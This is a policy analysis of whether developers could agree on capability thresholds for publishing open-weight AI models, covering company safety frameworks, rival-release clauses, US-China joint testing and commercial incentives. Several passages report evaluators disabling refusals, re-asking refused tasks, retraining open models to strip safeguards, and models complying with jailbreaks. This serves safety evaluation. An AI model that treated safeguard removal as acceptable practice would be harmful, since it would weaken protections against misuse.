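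Google would probably find that the model had reached its biological level if the extra expected harm was severe. The model would then need further safeguards, and Google would face the same problem of making them last. Under Nvidia's system, the model should get a high capability score and closer review, but the outcome would depend on the reviewers. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia would require at least controlled deployment if the model had crossed the yellow line, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download it. They would call for suspension if it had crossed the red line.

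Mistral and Z.ai have no published threshold for deciding whether this model's risk is intolerable, so they would have only their Seoul promise to guide them. The Chinese commitments would not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to withhold the model.

In this case the developers with detailed thresholds would probably all keep the weights private. Now suppose that another company has already published a model that helps novices just as much. OpenAI would still rate the new model High, since its baseline remains 2021, but OpenAI could require weaker safeguards under a clause in its framework. If Meta ran an uplift study and gave the control group the other company's model, it would find almost no uplift. Meta could then conclude that its own model was safe to publish, even though the model would help a novice as much as before.

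### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2025, when it prepared gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In July it delayed the release to run more safety tests, and in August it published the weights. It tested a worst-case version of the larger model, built to approximate what a capable adversary might do with the weights.

OpenAI asked whether such an adversary could raise the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and concluded that the worst-case version stayed below High in both. It also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general. It found that existing open models, as released, came close to the worst-case version on most of the biological tests. OpenAI judged that publication might add a little to the capabilities already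 available, but would not advance them substantially.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article for the newsletter Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that this approach "may seem sensible", but object that it compares each release with a "moving target", that it depends on OpenAI's internal framework, and that the company made the decision without outside oversight. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have since appeared online. This supports OpenAI's decision to test a worst-case version, because OpenAI would have learned little from testing the ordinary version about what people would soon be running.

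The criticism that the standard shifts over time applies to only half of OpenAI's assessment. The comparison with other open models would become easier to pass with every new release, but the High threshold would not, because OpenAI ties it to a 2021 baseline. If gpt-oss had passed only the comparison, the case for publishing it would have been much weaker. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's methods, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions, but the experts had no power to stop the release.

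DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, and Özcan and colleagues note that neither presented comparable evaluations. The models may have been just as safe, but OpenAI had spent time and money on a check that its competitors could skip. The next developer to compare its model with existing open models would also have to include DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals release

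The marginal risk section of OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

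The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak protection when the rival has published its weights. If people can easily remove the rival's safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards only need to be slightly better. Even without this section, OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

Meta has no clause with a comparable list of conditions. It considers competitors' models earlier, as part of the baseline for its assessment. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and uses information about them when assessing the risk that remains after safeguards. The framework doesn't require Meta to announce that a rival's release has made its own easier to justify, but Meta promises to publish the results for the comparison models.

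A similar rule applies to the security of unreleased weights. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, requires developers to protect such weights with encryption and limits on staff access. The duty does not apply to a model that is inferior to an open-weight model already on the market, so one company's release can end another company's duty. The exemption is reasonable enough, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

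If every developer considered only the risk its own model added to what was already available, the danger available to the public could rise in steps that each looked acceptable. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single number could measure dangerous capability, and that each developer may publish a model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. If each uses its full allowance once, the first developer raises the level from 100 to 110, the second to 121, and the eleventh and last to 100 × 1.1^11, or about 285. Every developer would have followed the rule, even though it would have barred any of them from publishing the eleventh model at the start.

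Clauses about rival releases can lower a threshold even faster, because a single release is enough. One developer might publish a dangerous model because it had no threshold, made a mistake in testing, or interpreted "substantial" generously. The others could then relax their requirements, and the least cautious developer would in practice set the threshold for all of them. Companies have commercial reasons to do so. Mark Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open weights in August 2026 as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

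The case for such clauses is still strong. Withholding a model no more dangerous than one already free to download protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. A rule with no exception could also push users towards the developer that took the least care. A fixed baseline also gets harder to defend as it ages. In the earlier example, a model no better than those already available would raise novices' success from 10% to 30% by OpenAI's measure, so it could count as dangerous indefinitely even though it helped novices no more than existing models do.

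Companies that expect others to break an agreement may also refuse to join it unless they can abandon their own commitment in response. The prospect of such a response might discourage the first release, since a company gains less by publishing a dangerous model if its competitors will quickly match it.

These arguments are most convincing when the second model duplicates the first, which it often won't. A model with the same score on a biological test might run on cheaper hardware, make fewer mistakes, or give beginners clearer explanations. A clause that treated two models as comparable because of one benchmark would miss these differences. Meta recognises part of this problem, as it may take into account the cost of misuse and barriers such as access to computing power.

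An agreement could keep an exception for rival releases without letting any developer use it alone. The parties could measure every model against the same fixed baseline and change it only by joint decision after testing the rival's model. In the example with the 10% allowance, all eleven developers could then publish models up to a level of 110, and none could go higher until the group agreed to raise the baseline.

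## Could the parties check that a threshold is being kept?

Anyone can download a published model and check it. But an agreement to withhold dangerous models would need tests before publication, while the developer still controls the weights. Rivals have strong reasons to refuse each other access to unpublished models.

### The case for easy verification

In The Wire China in June 2026, Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, argued that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Their main reason is that researchers in any country can download such a model and test whether it meets a standard. To test a closed model, foreign researchers must either trust the developer or build special infrastructure for access. This difference matters because the two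 governments trust each other so little.

Loke and Casper also think the two countries want similar things. Both governments promote open models, and a serious incident involving an open model could turn the public in both countries against them. The models also cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, yet Chinese companies made 41% of the models downloaded from it. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, and they warn that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

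A test in April 2026 supports their main point. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights on cloud computers to measure how capable the model was. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. On its own tests, some of them unpublished, CAISI found the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

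DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look stronger than CAISI's did. Under a release threshold, a developer that wanted to publish would instead prefer its model to look weak. An outside check could catch that too. A breach would also be hard to hide, since a developer can only break the agreement by publishing the model, which gives everyone else the evidence.

### Why the check has to come first

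By the time testers have that evidence, other people have the model, and nobody can recall it. Suppose testers discover three weeks after a release that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. They could warn the authorities, and the other parties could penalize the developer. A penalty might deter the next breach, but it would not remove the copies already on private machines. The kind of verification Loke and Casper describe therefore could not by itself prevent the open-model disaster they want to avoid.

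A model intended for open release is closed until its weights are published, so to test it fully before then, outsiders need the weights or supervised use of them on the developer's machines. The developer might fear that a foreign government would copy the weights or pass technical secrets to a competitor. Officials have similar worries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that concerns over access and verification could disrupt any talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI safety.

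Testers can sometimes avoid this problem when a developer launches a model on its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's cyber capabilities on 23 July, before that deadline.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI, 2026) describes two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*.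 Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network without human help, once someone had given it initial access. Real networks would often be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

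Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The testers had to disable the safeguards around the closed American models to measure those models' full ability. For a release threshold, the capability scores matter more than Kimi K3's failure to refuse, because users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

Testing through a service has limits. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. A company that runs the service can also record the test questions and train its next model on them. Ten attempts at a simulated attack are also too few for a precise threshold. If the threshold were one success in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10% would be missed about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

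Neither AISI nor CAISI could have delayed the release of Kimi K3. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could have, and infers that officials did not consider the model's open distribution an unacceptable risk.

### Are the official tests measuring the same things?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first part of the tests was a set of 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. V4 Pro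 matched a model released five months before it.

The second part used simulated networks, including The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at cyberattacks even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the open models had apparently been catching up.

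V4 Pro therefore has at least four different estimates of how far it trailed the best models:

| Source of the estimate | What it covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| AISI, short tasks | Specific cyber skills | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | A long attack on a simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |

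These figures can all be right, because they describe different abilities. But they show that results depend heavily on the choice of test, even when two allied governments examine the same weights. A gap in months is also a poor release threshold, because open models could stay six months behind indefinitely while becoming far more dangerous. An agreement would need a fixed level of performance on named tasks, which both AISI's and CAISI's tests could supply for cyberattacks. AISI cautions that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so biology would need separate tests.

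The Chinese government's best-known comparable test was a 2025 assessment of 15 open-weight coding models by CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that when CAICT tested whether people without expertise could get the models to write attack code, 32.7% of attempts produced working code, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. It also reports that the models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.

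A model can fail to produce attack code because it lacks the skill or because it refuses, and CAICT's figures combine the two. A release threshold should separate them, because only a lack of skill gives much protection after publication. AISI tried to measure skill. When V4 Pro refused some of its tasks, AISI asked again a few times until it complied. A model with strong refusals and excellent hacking skills could therefore do well on CAICT's test and still alarm AISI.

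The two countries also have different priorities. CAICT reports that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to the most severe risks and to malicious intentions. But American tests have covered politics too. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that three older DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group checked DeepSeek's R1 for "content security" and found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A common test would have to leave out political questions, since the two governments want opposite answers to some of them.

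The technical methods are more alike than the official priorities. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, which has models attack networks of several machines and combine several flaws, much as AISI's simulations do. PACEbench also includes real defences, which AISI's simulations lack. None of the seven models the researchers tested got past those defences. If AISI and the Shanghai laboratory designed a cyber test together, they would start from similar ideas.

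### What a common test would need

The parties would need test tasks they can share without revealing dangerous information or the answers. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could teach someone how to make one. Even harmless tasks lose their value as tests once developers can train on them, which is why CAISI includes unpublished tasks in its evaluations. But if each party keeps its tasks secret, the others cannot tell whether they are fair.

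CAISI's scoring method suggests a way to compare results without exchanging tasks. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and is one half when ability equals difficulty. Because the probability depends only on the difference between θ and δ, two testers with different tasks can measure the same ability on scales that differ by a constant.

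They can find the constant by testing the same published models. If one model scores 1.0 on London's scale and 0.2 on Beijing's, the testers add 0.8 to every Beijing score, so a new model that scores 0.9 in Beijing would score 1.7 in London. In practice they would use a dozen or more models to make the adjustment reliable. If those models ranked differently in the two cities, the testers would know that their tasks were measuring different abilities. Open-weight models are well suited to this because both sides can run exactly the same ones. The advantage that Loke and Casper describe would therefore help even with tests before release.

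An agreement would also have to say how hard testers must try. Models usually do better with more attempts, better tools and more tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each simulated attack. It thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models could do, because it did not tune its set-up to them. A tester who wanted a domestic company's model to pass could keep its score low by making little effort. The agreement could prevent this by setting minimum numbers of attempts and tokens.

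Giving each model the same number of attempts might still make cheap models look safer than they are. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run V4 Pro 71 times, and might succeed once even if ten test runs had all failed. Setting the test budget in money as well as tokens would reflect more realistically what attackers could do, although prices change.

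Testers would also have to allow for later retraining. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the best current protections withstand a few dozen, or perhaps a couple of hundred, training steps aimed at removing them. He also found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. Testers should therefore remove a model's refusals before measuring what it can do, or ask the developer for a version without them. They should also train it further in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

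Even a thorough test cannot anticipate every method attackers may have a year after release, when the published model will still be available to them. The parties could allow for this by setting the threshold somewhat below the level they consider dangerous. A wide margin would block models that never become a threat, so developers would have a reason to argue for a narrow one. There is little evidence to settle that argument. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) describes the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature in China and elsewhere.

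### Who could run it?

Neither superpower's official tester looks neutral to the other. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates". Many of the measurements may still be sound, such as the finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for the American models. But DeepSeek is unlikely to trust CAISI with an unreleased model. American companies would also have doubts about CAICT, because it answers to a Chinese ministry and has withheld the names of the models behind most of its results.

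A more realistic arrangement would have each country test its own developers' models before release and let the others repeat the tests afterwards. The home tester would run the agreed tasks, share the scores, and record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After publication, foreign testers could download the model, use the hash to confirm that it was the one tested, and run the tasks themselves. They would probably discover a false pass within weeks. One dangerous model might still be released, but the country responsible would then struggle to persuade the others to accept its next test results.

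For this to work, the home testers need power over the developers and enough money to test their models. The US programme of voluntary safety reviews apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). CAISI's annual budget is only $15 million, while AISI has almost $90 million, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The article adds that China has no specialised central body for AI safety. Several agencies share authority over its AI companies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to unreleased models.

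China has some of what it would need to check a threshold. Under CAICT's 2026 programme, companies register their models for testing and receive certificates. China's main standards body for AI safety has a working group chaired by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a CAICT official among the vice-chairs, so people who know how to test for severe risks could also help write the rules. Beijing may also be moving towards security reviews for the most capable open models, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. But the developers themselves have published few results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that only nine of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies had published safety results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies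 may have run other tests privately.

Governments could also make access a condition of selling in their markets. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring a model to pass safety tests before its developer can sell it in the United States. This could influence Moonshot and Alibaba, which want a share of the revenue when other companies host their models. It would have less effect on a developer that only wanted to give its weights away, and American users could still download them from servers abroad.

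Joint testing across the US–China divide seems hardly to have begun. Only allies took part in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, and no well-documented government test of an advanced model has included a Chinese body, though an unpublicised one may have. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, observed that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety evaluations. The committee called for shared testing tools and platforms in a report led by a Chinese academic and a Cambridge academic. A possible Chinese partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents as the country's counterpart to the Western institutes.

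*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to exchange technical practices on shared risks and to keep open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. That would rule out negotiating a release threshold for now, but it would leave room for a small joint exercise. British, American and Chinese testers could each run their own cyber tasks on a model that is already public, such as Kimi K3, and compare the scores. This would show whether the testers could agree about that model, without requiring anyone to hand over an unreleased one.

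## What would firms and their governments lose if weights were withheld?

Developers that withheld their best models' weights would lose customers who refuse to send data to a foreign company's service, along with much of the free publicity that brings in paying users. Chinese start-ups such as Z.ai (Zhipu) would probably lose the most. Alibaba would lose less because it also sells computing services, and it chose to keep its newest flagship model closed in November 2026. Governments would mainly lose influence abroad. They could still run domestic models on their own machines, because developers can license weights privately without publishing them.

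### Why Z.ai publishes

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. In *The Z.ai Playbook*, a ChinaTalk interview from November 2025, Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product and AI strategy, said the top priority was contributing to research, which a company might be expected to say in public. He also gave commercial reasons, which are easier to believe because they are less flattering.

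One was trust. Li said that people in the United States "just don't accept your API", the connection that lets customers' software use a model running on the developer's computers. They want their data to stay in the country. If the weights are public, they can run the model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who took part in the interview, said he could not sign up for such an API at work either, although he used several Chinese models when training his own.

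Li's other commercial reason was publicity. DeepSeek had shown that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its own service. American attention also helps Z.ai sell at home, because Chinese technology media follow what well-known people in Silicon Valley post about new models, and Chinese companies consider a developer's reputation abroad. Z.ai previously assumed it could sell directly to Chinese businesses and ignore the rest of the world.

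Publishing weights makes it harder for Z.ai to sell its service. Customers ask why they should pay when they could run the same model themselves, so Z.ai tries to offer faster responses, extra tools and a coding subscription. Alibaba and ByteDance can earn money from cloud computing whichever model their customers use. Z.ai has no cloud business, so it has to make the model itself the selling point, Li told the newsletter AI Proem.

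If Z.ai had to withhold its weights, it could still save part of the business by licensing them to American hosts, which would keep the data in the United States. But each host would have to sign a contract with a Chinese developer, and researchers could no longer try the model first and recommend it to others. Z.ai would also have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic as a closed service, without the open weights that made Americans willing to consider it.

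A delay would hurt much less. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026 for subscribers only and said it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening", according to *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, a software developer's running notes on Chinese models (Willison, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic's security researchers had reported that GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4% of trials on one test, compared with 6% for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have been reacting to findings like these, and in any case it was willing to let paying customers use the model first.

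### Computing capacity and adoption

A shortage of computing power probably strengthens the case for publishing weights. Rising demand and US export controls were making computing resources a growing constraint at Z.ai, three people with direct knowledge said in Liu and Osawa's *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*. Moonshot's chips were under such strain in July 2026 that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026).

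Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the users that the developer cannot. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven providers offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, and most charged the same as Moonshot. The evidence for this explanation comes more from the companies' circumstances than from their own statements, since Li's account to ChinaTalk focused on trust and fame.

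Moonshot also found a way to earn money from those other providers. Under its licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, large commercial users only had to display the model's name. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Large hosting companies have good reason to comply because, unlike anonymous users, they can easily be identified and sued. Moonshot could sign much the same agreements without publishing the weights, but it would lose the many smaller users who make the model worth hosting.

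Stanford HAI reports that Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers' models. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. These figures measure interest better than income. Chinese developers, like Western ones, hope that people who use a free model will later buy other products from them, but Stanford HAI considers it uncertain how much they will earn this way.

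A high threshold might not affect most of this adoption, because few people can run a model with trillions of weights. But small models are catching up. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights and fits on a reasonably powerful laptop, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. Willison notes that this was one point less than GLM-5.2, a model nearly 28 times its size. A capability threshold that affected only a few very large models in its first year could reach the popular small ones soon afterwards, and firms and governments would then lose more by keeping the agreement.

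### Alibaba's changes of policy

Alibaba has long published the weights of many Qwen models while keeping its largest, the "Max" line, for paying customers, as it did with Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026. On 19 July it previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights, which Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* called a change of business strategy. It published them in August, but kept the next Max model, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

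Alibaba (2026) described Qwen3.8-Max's abilities at length when it launched the model, but did not explain why it was publishing the weights. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, suggested that President Xi Jinping had influenced the decision. On 17 July, two days before Alibaba promised to publish the weights, Xi had called on an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Competition could explain the timing equally well. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 three days before Alibaba's promise, with the weights to follow. Alibaba would already have trained its own model, which has 2.4 trillion weights, but it could have decided in those three days to publish it.

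Alibaba's return to a closed flagship makes it harder to believe that the company took Xi's speech as an order, because it would have been disobeying him within four months. The signal from Beijing may have changed in between, since the government published the draft Announcement No. 48 in October. But Alibaba also had commercial reasons to withhold weights. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, its technical team argued in January 2026 for publishing weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from its service. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

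Even when Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, it kept some features for the hosted version. The published version handles only text, while the hosted version also accepts images and has built-in tools, according to the model card that Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, released with the weights. Alibaba attached its own licence to the weights, and it planned to ask major users for a share of their revenue, as The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026) reports.

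Danger is not an obvious reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than overseas customers paid for Qwen3.8-Max. Customers who might have run the earlier model themselves can use the new one only through Alibaba, but at a lower price.

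Alibaba has promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models soon, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). A release threshold might require a similar arrangement, with the strongest model closed and weaker ones open, so Alibaba is already accepting much of the loss that a threshold would impose and getting nothing in return. That does not make it a dependable partner, because a company that closes a model to protect its revenue may open the next one when a competitor starts taking its customers.

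### Meta and Mistral

In an open letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing model weights would not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also wrote that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI, as its apps had depended on Apple's rules for phones. If outside developers improved Meta's models and the tools around them, Meta would benefit too.

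The part about Apple gives Meta a reason to have its own models, but little reason to publish them. The argument about revenue is stronger, but it depends on Meta's business staying as it was. If Meta starts to earn substantial sums from selling access to its models, it will have the same reason as Alibaba to keep the best one closed. Meta retreated from open weights for a time, and Zuckerberg presented its return as a challenge to Chinese developers. Meta would therefore presumably lose less by withholding its weights if those developers withheld theirs too.

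Mistral presented open models from the start as an alternative to a handful of dominant AI companies. Its customers include businesses and public bodies that want to keep their data on machines they control, and it earns money by helping them install and adapt its models. Mistral has never published everything, and in 2025 Mistral Medium 3 was available only through the company and its partners, who could also install it on a customer's own machines. Mistral could therefore serve many of its best-paying customers without publishing weights. But it is much smaller than its American competitors, and offering a free model is one of the few ways it can get developers around the world to try its work.

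### What governments do to promote open models

No government in the three regions is known to require developers to publish model weights. Governments mostly encourage it, and some also offer funding or contracts. These forms of support create different obstacles to an agreement, because a minister can stop praising open models much more easily than a public agency can replace one it depends on.

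In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its models. It proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, but it did not require federal agencies to buy them. The following month, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a project to build fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and Nvidia added $77 million. Meta, OpenAI and Google would not have lost any of that money by withholding weights.

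China's top leaders encourage open-source AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 promoted the use of AI across the economy and encouraged universities and research institutes to consider open-source contributions when they assess academic work. It also called for helping countries in the Global South build up their AI capabilities. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that he attached no conditions, while China's planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. Xi also voiced concern about AI's advance in the same speech, according to The Wire China (2026). A World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, was founded at the conference.

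State funding has played a smaller part than this rhetoric might suggest. Stanford HAI found that the Chinese state supports open models mainly by creating good conditions for them, such as computing infrastructure and a large supply of trained engineers. Some local governments fund organisations that work with open-source communities, and state entities have invested in Z.ai. But DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct support, and China's premier invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company had become well known. At least 72 local government agencies were also using versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025.

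ByteDance is further evidence that Chinese companies are encouraged but not instructed to release open models, and that they can do well without releasing them. It keeps its Doubao models closed, yet Li believed that it dominated the Chinese market for hosted AI services.

In Europe the main aim is independence from foreign suppliers. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. EU money goes mostly to computing centres, research and adoption, and a company can benefit from all three without publishing a model. France has supported Mistral more directly. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has bought shares in the company, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

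| Government | Encouragement | Money | Procurement | Order to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan favours open models | Research computing; $75 million for a non-profit's open models | Plan sets no requirement to buy them | None known |
| China | AI+ plan; Xi's speech | Mostly indirect, with some local funding | At least 72 local agencies used DeepSeek by March 2025 | None known |
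| EU and France | Strategies for technological independence | Computing centres and research; French state investment in Mistral | Preference for European and open-source products; French military agreement with Mistral | None known |

### Would withholding undermine these policies?

The agreement between Mistral and the French armed forces shows that a government can use a domestic model on its own machines without the developer publishing it. The same applies in China, where, Cheung and Wang explain, officials, banks and the military want weights they can run offline on secret data, so that no supplier can cut them off. A permanent private licence would provide that. Publication is more convenient because thousands of agencies and businesses can use the model without negotiating, but national independence does not require letting people abroad download it.

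Influence abroad would be harder to keep if weights were withheld. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, received Japanese government funding and turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. People discovered the connection only by inspecting the model's configuration files, and Japan might not have funded the project if it had needed a contract with a Chinese company. Singapore's flagship model is also based on a Chinese one, Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, hopes that countries which adopt these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. He may be too optimistic about the rules, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to follow different ones. But open weights do give Chinese developers a place in other countries' AI industries that would be harder to gain with a closed service.

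Chinese policy also treats open models as a partial answer to American restrictions on chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was therefore two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. If a Chinese developer publishes its model, people elsewhere can improve it using chips that the developer could not buy. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware and software to the model, which makes it easier for users to do without Nvidia.

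This offset is limited. Publishing a model does not give its developer more chips to train the next one. Chipmakers such as Huawei could get the weights under a private agreement, so they would lose little if DeepSeek stopped publishing. Beijing would lose the improvements made by outside developers, whose value is hard to estimate. The policy depends on open models in general, so a threshold that blocked the release of only the most dangerous ones would still leave foreign developers plenty of Chinese models to build on. They might switch to an American model, though, if it were better and its developer had not joined the agreement.

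### When would a firm withhold?

Fear of such a switch makes withholding risky, and a small game shows how much trust withholding would take. Suppose several developers each have a model above the agreed threshold. Each must decide whether to release its model's weights, and none knows what the others will do. The numbers below stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and the harm its model might cause.

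| | All rivals withhold | At least one rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds | 3 | 0 |
| The developer releases | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

If everyone withholds, each developer gets 3. If everyone releases, each gets 2, because its model competes with the others' free models and the public faces more danger. A developer that withholds while others release gets 0, since it loses users without making anyone much safer. For simplicity, the table treats a release by one rival as being as bad as a release by all of them.

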